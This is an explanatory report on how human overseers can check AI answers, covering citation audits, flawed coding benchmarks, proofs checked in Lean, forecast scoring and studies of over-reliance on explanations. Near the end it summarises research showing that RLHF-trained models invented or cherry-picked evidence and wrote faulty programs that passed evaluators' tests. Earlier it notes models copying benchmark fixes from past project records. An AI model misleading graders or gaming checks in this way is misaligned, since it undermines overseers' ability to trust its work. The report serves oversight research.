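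The two deep research agents in the study, which run many searches and write a long report, together invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounts for most of the gap, since OpenAI's invented only 3.5%.

Software can remove most of these errors. When the same researchers gave three newer models a tool to run the check during writing, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors or charged for access. A smaller model ran the tool but kept suggesting addresses that had already failed. Even a perfect version of the tool would not show whether a source supports the claim, and a model required only to provide a working link could replace an invented source with an irrelevant one.

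Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used a pipeline called SourceCheckup to test whether the sources cited in medical answers support them. They put 800 questions to seven models and compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, so nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024), found that GPT-4 with web search invented no web addresses but had much the same problem with unsupported statements.

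Later systems have not clearly solved this problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited web research reports by 14 models, the leading ones of which have since been superseded. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but a judge model found the stated facts in the cited source only 39% to 77% of the time.

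For two models, the researchers also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, each could make before writing. The table shows the share of cited facts that their sources supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have many pages to combine. Their method may exaggerate the problem. When a citation ends a passage, their program attaches it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to support. If longer searches lead to longer passages, this could explain part of the fall.

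An audit's result can depend more on how it counts partial support than on which system it tests. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gave research agents unsolved biomedical questions and examined 4,649 of their citations to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the statement in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. Counting partial support as success therefore raises the success rate from 37% to 84%. A different judge model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. The study found no detectable link between wrong-paper citations and how well grounded the answer was otherwise, so overseers can't count on finding these citations by looking for poorly grounded answers.

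*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and research systems on 303 questions. With ordinary web search, 31% of GPT-5's citations supported the statement they accompanied, compared with 79% in deep research mode. Invented addresses follow the opposite pattern, so neither kind of system is safer in every respect. Some other results are hard to reconcile. For Perplexity's research mode, the audit found that 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, but that 58% of citations were accurate.

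These audits all use language models to judge whether sources support claims. In the 2024 medical study, the model agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. Venkit and colleagues used a model to make about 80,000 decisions, after comparing its decisions with people's in 100 cases and finding a correlation of 0.62.

An imperfect judge distorts the results predictably. Suppose it is right 88% of the time, whether or not the source supports the statement. If sources support 90% of statements, the judge will pass only about 80%, because it wrongly fails 10.8% of all statements and wrongly passes 1.2%. It correctly fails another 8.8%, so more than half of the statements it fails are in fact supported. An overseer should therefore treat a failed statement as a reason to open the source.

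*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an audit of news answers that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from four assistants. The EBU and BBC report at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Significant sourcing problems appeared in 72% of answers from Google's Gemini and in fewer than 25% from each of the other assistants. In the BBC's own share of the work, 37% of answers had a significant issue, down from 51% in an earlier study.

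### Errors that survive a look at the source

An overseer can tell that a real source doesn't support a claim by opening it and looking for the passage. Even if every citation is accurate, the answer can still contain other errors.

The sources may support each part of a claim but not the whole. Imagine that one study shows a coating halving corrosion and another shows corrosion causing 60% of pipe bursts. A utility's report cites both and concludes that the coating will prevent 30% of bursts. Both citations pass the check, but neither study supports the conclusion, which assumes that the utility can coat every pipe and that halving corrosion halves the bursts it causes. A checker that splits the sentence into atomic facts can miss the inference, so the overseer should list it as a separate claim.

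An answer can also mislead by omission. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that covers her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. Every statement may have support, and the gap does not lower the score. In the utility's case, the coating study might report on its next page that a fifth of the coated plates blistered. The manager would find that by reading the rest of the paper, but would need a separate search to find a trial by another group that showed no benefit.

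That search can fail if its wording assumes the answer. A query for "epoxy coating reduces corrosion" tends to find pages that agree. Venkit and colleagues tested 168 debate questions phrased to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. In the research modes, 55% to 95% of answers were one-sided. An automatic checker that builds its queries from the claim can repeat the slant. Searching for the opposite claim, and for the subject in neutral terms, is an easy precaution.

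Several sources that agree may all depend on one. Suppose a page about coatings is four times as likely to report a halving if the halving is real than if it is not, and the manager starts out undecided. One such page makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. Three pages that reached the result independently make them 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of the pages copied the third, the odds are still 4 to 1. Copies often share wording, an unusual figure or a mistake, and the manager can follow their references back to see how many people took their own measurements. The same caution applies when several AI models agree.

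Some sources now come from AI systems too. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were to works that do not exist. A person who follows a chain of references may reach an invented one in a paper under a human author's name. People can also plant falsehoods deliberately. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites evidence that Russian propagandists have got disinformation into Western AI systems. Its method rates a source's credibility separately from whether the answer matches the source, because an answer can accurately repeat a false source.

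Many automatic checks give the same verdict when a source doesn't mention a claim as when it contradicts the claim, although a missing mention is often much weaker evidence that the claim is false. Min and colleagues examined a sample of Perplexity's unsupported facts. One was that an actor had given money to charity. His Wikipedia page did not mention this, but it may well be true. Another was that the actress Julia Faye had appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her page nor the film's mentioned this, which is stronger evidence of an error because such pages usually list cast members. An overseer should keep "contradicted" and "not found" apart, and when a fact is not found, ask whether the source would have mentioned it if it were true.

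When good sources disagree, comparing what they tested is a better way to decide than counting them. Two coating trials may have got different results because one used salt water and the other used clay. Both can then be right, but the clay trial is the one that matters to this city. If nobody has tested the coating in clay, no search will settle whether it works there, so the utility would have to bury some coated plates and dig them up a year later.

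## Checking answers by test, proof or outcome

Overseers can check some answers without trusting the model. They can run a program on the answer, put a proof through a mechanical checker, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. They can also test a claim physically. Burying coated plates in the city's clay, for example, would give the same result whatever the model had written. All these checks require a specification, an exact statement of what counts as a right answer, and a mistake in the specification can let a wrong answer through or reject a right one.

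### Running a test

Claim 2 was that the repair schedule stays within the crew and budget limits. Suppose the utility has six crews and a budget of £4 million. An engineer writes a script that counts the crews at work each day, adds up the costs and lists every entry that breaks a limit. The script checks the whole schedule in under a second, so she doesn't need to sample entries.

The script tests only what she wrote down. If it counts crews but ignores where they are, it will pass a schedule that sends crew 3 to opposite ends of the city on the same morning. It will also pass one that closes both roads to the hospital at once, because nobody listed that as a limit. Claim 2 would still be true of that second schedule, but the managers would not want it.

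When the answer is a program, testers usually can't run it on every input. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 and wrong for 2100, so someone who tries a hundred recent dates won't find the error. Testing on random inputs can give an upper bound on the error rate. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests have only about a 5% chance of missing the fault. But that bound applies only if the program is used on the same mix of inputs, and an attacker looking for a weakness will pick the rare ones.

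### Two audits of coding tests

Developers compare coding models on large sets of tasks that programs mark automatically, so errors in the tests affect many verdicts at once. One such set, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The model gets a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change without seeing the tests. The marking program then runs some tests that failed before the original fix and others that already passed, and the model's change must pass all of them.

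OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each task. At least six engineers later reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

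In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes. One task was to make a diagram tool read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the task description. One original fix dealt with three bugs in a modular arithmetic function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

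The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed. The audit found 82 flawed tasks among the 138, so at least 16.4% of the full 500 are flawed. That selection would also tend to exclude tasks whose tests accept wrong fixes, because such tests make a task look easy. The audit is therefore good evidence of false rejection but provides little evidence about false acceptance.

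OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of tasks that are unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests at 15% to 24%.

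This time OpenAI also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Passing an incomplete fix is more dangerous for someone about to install the code than wrongly rejecting a fix, because a rejection at least prompts another look.

A model can also pass a flawed test because it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's chain of thought mentioned the software version that had introduced it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' records of past changes. Copying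 may not matter to an overseer who only wants a bug fixed, but it makes the score too high if she is using it to predict how the model will do on her own company's code.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof can cover every input, including the year 2100. Lean, the proof assistant AI companies used for most of the results below, is also a programming language. The writer states a theorem in Lean's notation and then gives a proof, in which each step has to follow from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. Lean expands the proof into a fully explicit form, and its kernel, a small core program, checks each step. For example, a proof that derives "*a* is at most *c*" from "*a* is at most *b*" and "*b* is at most *c*" has to supply both facts and the rule that connects them.

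A proof assistant's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, so an overseer has to trust the kernel but doesn't have to trust the model or read the proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents wrote in 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has led a human effort to do the same since 2024, compiled the code and ran checks on it himself.

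In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) applied the method to cryptographic software. Their tools translate code from the programming language Rust into Lean, and AI systems then write proofs that the translated code meets a mathematical specification. Because the kernel checks every proof, they rightly conclude that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" of the proofs. But the kernel cannot check whether the translation matches the original Rust code or whether the specification is the right one.

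Lean has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports one that made stable versions up to 4.33.1 show a bogus proof as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Running important proofs through several checkers written by different people in different languages is a good precaution, since the checkers are unlikely to share a bug.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

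Suppose a manager asks for a formal proof that the repair schedule stays within budget. The model writes the claim as "budget − cost ≥ 0", with both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives less than zero, so 4 − 5 is 0. If the budget is £4 million and the schedule costs £5 million, the statement becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true. Lean will accept a proof of it whatever the schedule costs. Writing "cost ≤ budget" fixes this, because 5 ≤ 4 is false. A manager who didn't know about Lean's subtraction would think the two versions meant the same thing.

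Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, described in a March talk how a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a file-compression library, and proved the new version correct for "every possible input" (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). The theorem, which he displayed in another talk in May, covers inputs smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte. It also establishes only that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left files unchanged at both steps would satisfy the theorem too. The AI's version had also passed zlib's ordinary tests, which is some evidence about what the theorem leaves out.

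Checking a formal statement takes much less reading than checking its proof, but the reader has to know Lean, the subject and every definition the statement uses. She also has to check the axioms, because someone could add the conclusion itself as an axiom. This is quick because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem.

### The mathematics of 2026

During 2026, AI systems began producing proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. In February, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten and acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. By August, OpenAI was attaching formal proofs to its results, with a manuscript and a Lean certificate for each of the ten in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical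 computer science*. Lean doesn't check attribution, and experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the agents took about 88 hours to find a proof that the motion can break down, and another 17 to formalise the proof and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Two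 weeks later, the people interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

Then a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that they don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct, so mathematicians who want to build on that argument have to check it separately. Official recognition will take longer, because the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of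 at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. It claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had formalised 300 of 719 main results, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

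Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, and Mint lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons. Lean would reject a proof step with the wrong sign, but it can't check whether a theorem's hypotheses match the problem mathematicians posed. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. At that point the 42% was the share of results for which Lean had accepted a proof of some statement, though not necessarily the intended one.

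Human readers have to check the other 58%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Reading them is slow. The release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. In late November the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the solution had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. The proof had still not passed verification, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article.

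Later that autumn, experts focused on checking the statement of a result and left checking its proof to a computer. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists checked that the formal version, about a million lines of Lean, matched the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, though they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the result covers only the first half of the Millennium problem, and that the physicists had published the Lean code but not the written proof.

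On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where a function that encodes the prime numbers equals zero. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. A day later, people who develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks.

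| What they checked | How | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is right | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it as part of Mathlib | A proof of something else |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output | Missing or broken files |
| The code proves that statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's | A lookalike theorem or an altered definition |
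| The proof is valid | Several checkers, some by outside developers, accepted an exported copy | A bug in Lean or malicious code in the files |

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. It is hard to imagine a more thorough external check, but a famous conjecture is the easiest case, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Most of the October problems are far more obscure, so fewer people can judge whether a formal statement states them correctly.

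The Riemann proof also settled one of the October claims. One manuscript claimed that Riemann's function has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This follows from the full hypothesis, which says that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. So the claim is true, but the October argument for it could still be wrong.

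### Scoring a forecast

Claim 3, that bursts will fall by 20% within two years, is too vague to score. The managers have to decide which records count, which year to compare with and whether a fall of 25% would also make the forecast correct. They might settle on "the repair log for 2028 will show at least 20% fewer bursts than the log for 2026" and ask the model for a probability. If the utility later changes what its staff record as a burst, the forecast could be scored as correct even though the pipes burst as often as before.

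A common measure of the answer's accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the model gives 80% and bursts fall as predicted, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they don't, it scores 0.64. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The rule gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A forecast of 100% scores 0 four times in five and 1 otherwise, for a worse average of 0.20.

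One score is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and a record takes time to build. Suppose a model gives 80% to each of fifty independent events. If it is well calibrated, about 40 will happen, though any number from 35 to 45 would be normal. An overconfident model whose "80%" events happen only 70% of the time would average 35, so even fifty results may not expose it. If each forecast takes two years to resolve, the model will probably be out of use before the results are in. The managers could ask for monthly forecasts in each of twelve districts and have 144 results within a year. But these would not be independent, because one cold spell bursts pipes all over the city. And a model that predicts next month well may still predict 2028 poorly.

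Some forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. Claim 3 is about what will happen if the utility adopts the plan, so if the managers reject it, nobody will find out whether bursts would have fallen.

### Catching contradictions before the outcome

Overseers can sometimes show that a forecast is wrong without waiting for the outcome, by asking related questions and comparing the answers. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the utility will have 80 or fewer pipe bursts in 2028, and in a separate conversation gives a 45% chance that it will have 90 or fewer. Any year with 80 or fewer bursts also has 90 or fewer, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first. It is 25 percentage points lower, so at least one of the two must be off by 12.5 points or more.

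Another way to measure the contradiction is to imagine betting against the model at its own prices. A bettor sells it a ticket for 70p that pays £1 if there are 80 or fewer bursts, and buys one from it for 45p that pays £1 if there are 90 or fewer. This leaves her 25p ahead. If there are 80 or fewer bursts, the two £1 payments cancel out, and if there are more than 90, neither ticket pays, so she keeps the 25p in both cases. If there are between 81 and 90, she collects another £1.

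Other contradictions only appear when the overseer combines several answers. Suppose the model puts the chance of a mild winter at 40%, and the chance of reaching the target at 90% after a mild winter and 50% otherwise. These imply an overall chance of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%. If the model gives 80% when the overseer asks for it directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, though the check doesn't identify which.

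*Automation and Validation* describes consistency checks as often easy to carry out, and necessary but not sufficient. A model that overstates the effect of coating in every answer could pass all of them. The checks still seem to give some information about accuracy. Daniel Paleka and other researchers reported in 2024 that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. Training a model to be consistent could weaken that link, since the model could learn to make its answers agree without learning anything about pipes. The questions should go into separate conversations, because a model that sees its earlier answer can adjust the next one to fit.

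## What people do with sources and explanations

A source or a test result helps an overseer only if she looks at it and draws the right conclusion. When a model gives reasons for its answer, she may read those instead, because they are shorter and already on the screen. Researchers have studied this by showing people AI answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI. In most of these experiments, an "explanation" is the text a model gives to support its answer, whether or not that text reflects how the model reached it.

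### Reading the model's reasons

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to mark 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages chosen by a search program, or an explanation that the long-superseded GPT-3.5 wrote from the same passages.

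| What the workers saw | Accuracy where the model's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all the claims, workers scored 59% when they saw only the claim, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. Reading an explanation took one minute per claim, while reading passages took two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, workers who read it did worse than chance. The model's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so workers would probably have scored higher by copying every verdict.

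For the "both sides" group, the model wrote one argument that each claim was true and another that it was false, similar to a single-round debate. This reduced over-reliance, but workers did worse on claims where the ordinary explanation would have been right. The model could write a convincing argument for a falsehood, for example by inventing a third-place ranking for a baseball manager who was fifth. Workers who got both passages and an explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than those who got passages alone. With 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

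Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

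| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations or sources because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

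The best format depends on how often the AI system is right. With Theta, which was right 50% of the time, people did best with sources alone, answering 52.6% of questions correctly. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 74% with sources and an explanation, but only 69% with sources alone. They would still accept fewer wrong answers with sources alone, which may matter more to a water utility about to spend millions based on an answer.

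Some people caught wrong explanations, often because the explanation contradicted itself. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when workers who saw only an explanation correctly overruled a wrong one, they did so by noticing a contradiction in 41% of cases. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil began with "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three explanations had contradictions, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the questions. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer chances to catch wrong answers this way.

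### Opening the sources

Kim and colleagues found that 189 of their 308 participants never clicked a link to a source, and that participants opened at least one source in only 26% of the cases where they could have. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and just under 20% for those who had no links. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even among those who opened a source, 63% got the answer wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

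People open evidence much more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. The same page had two evidence documents, hidden behind boxes that opened with one click. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

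The layout is probably not the only reason for the difference. The task was about checking facts, which may have made people more careful, and many of the explanations quoted the documents. Participants also had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing "more research", which drew attention to whether the evidence was good enough. They did not have to do that research, so choosing it took little effort. They used wrong predictions 36% of the time, but this figure can't be compared directly with the agreement rates for Theta, because Theta's users had to commit to an answer.

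Explanations still reduced the amount of evidence people opened. Among participants who got only a verdict and a certainty figure, 83% opened all of it, compared with 57% of those who also got an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who got an explanation of the system's uncertainty. Yet Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups in how often they used wrong predictions. An explanation that quotes a document can show readers where to look, so they may need to read less. It could also mislead them by quoting out of context, which would be harder to notice in documents longer than the ones in this study.

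Participants could not see who had published the documents, and many complained about it. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its language and format, and gave more credit to documents with statistics. People could likewise give more credit to a model's answer if it cites many figures, whether or not the figures are right.

### Whole documents, passages and explanations

Overseers often have to check whether an AI system has summarised a document correctly. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested three ways to help with this. For each of three articles about threatened animals, they prepared answers to five questions, such as where the study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One group of 54 people checked the answers against the full article, another against three passages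 picked by a search program, and another against a model's explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

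The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made very different mistakes. The last two rows are estimates calculated from the figures above them. For example, per 100 answers, people in the explanation group made 19.2 mistakes and accepted 16.5 more answers than the 70 that were right, which means about 18 false acceptances and one false rejection. People given passages erred in the other direction, rejecting more right answers than either of the other groups.

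The experiment's design probably made the explanations look worse. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct, but the researchers had told that model to justify the answer. It still sometimes flagged a wrong answer, but it might have done so more often if told to look for errors. People who read its explanations also trusted the answering AI more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group.

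Accuracy also depended on the kind of answer. All three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as "Scotland" for the location of a study. On answers that combined information from several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal or a summary of the main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Irons and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, but the result makes sense because three paragraphs may leave out one of the threats, while a location can be confirmed from one sentence.

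### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a rule that would account for much of this: an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer. Suppose the question is whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers "yes" and draws the route, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The drawing can confirm that a route exists, but a line that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no route.

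A small change in the question can make the same kind of explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, a route to one of them isn't enough, because the person would need the shortest route to each. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can establish where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't establish that the reviewer liked the film, since the next paragraph may call it terrible.

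Fok and Weld support the rule with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, in which they looked for cases where a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. This happened in all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. In the other 24, it either didn't happen or happened just as well without the explanation. The table is less conclusive because they classified the explanations themselves, after the results were in. The later experiment by Irons and colleagues is a fairer test, and its results broadly fit the rule. Passages worked about as well as the full article for answers that one passage could confirm, and seemed to work less well for the rest.

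On this view, for a single decision, it matters more that an explanation can be verified than that it is faithful. People often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards, and a valid proof is just as good when it is produced this way. A list of every weight in a large model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

One objection is that verifying an answer can take longer than working it out. Suppose a job takes an engineer an hour, and the AI system gets it right 70% of the time. If she checks its answer first, she spends time on every check and still has to do the job herself in the 30% of cases where the answer is wrong. Checking therefore saves time only if it takes less than 42 minutes, or 70% of an hour. This assumes that the check is reliable and that a wrong answer gives her no head start. For many decisions, no reliable check exists. For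 example, no explanation can confirm today that a particular prisoner will reoffend or that a particular pipe will burst.

Another objection is that overseers rarely make just one decision. If a faithful explanation showed the utility's manager that a model had ranked pipes by age alone, she still couldn't tell whether the top-ranked pipe would burst, but she would know to distrust the ranking wherever soil matters more than age. Over a hundred decisions, that could help her more than a quick way to check one of them. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what a system is good at, and limit their argument to the single decision. In practice, though, a reader usually can't tell whether a language model's explanation is faithful.

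They also question how researchers measure over-reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time, she is wise to follow its advice, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. By that standard, some of the behaviour in these experiments was reasonable. In the 2023 study, workers who saw only the claim scored 59%, and the model scored 78%. Theta was much less accurate than real systems of the time, so a participant who assumed it was typical had some reason to agree with it. But an overseer who is meant to catch rare errors can't do so by always agreeing.

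### Training on human approval

If people approve of wrong answers that come with convincing reasons, training a model on their approval could make it better at convincing them without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using human preferences. The model's answers are usually graded by a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings.

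The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about a long text and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people hired online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one. In a pilot, the students had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so as an automatic stand-in for their approval, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

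After training, approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on which ratings the researchers used, and by 14.3 points on programming. Correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one set of ratings and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. Wen and colleagues report that the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the students devised.

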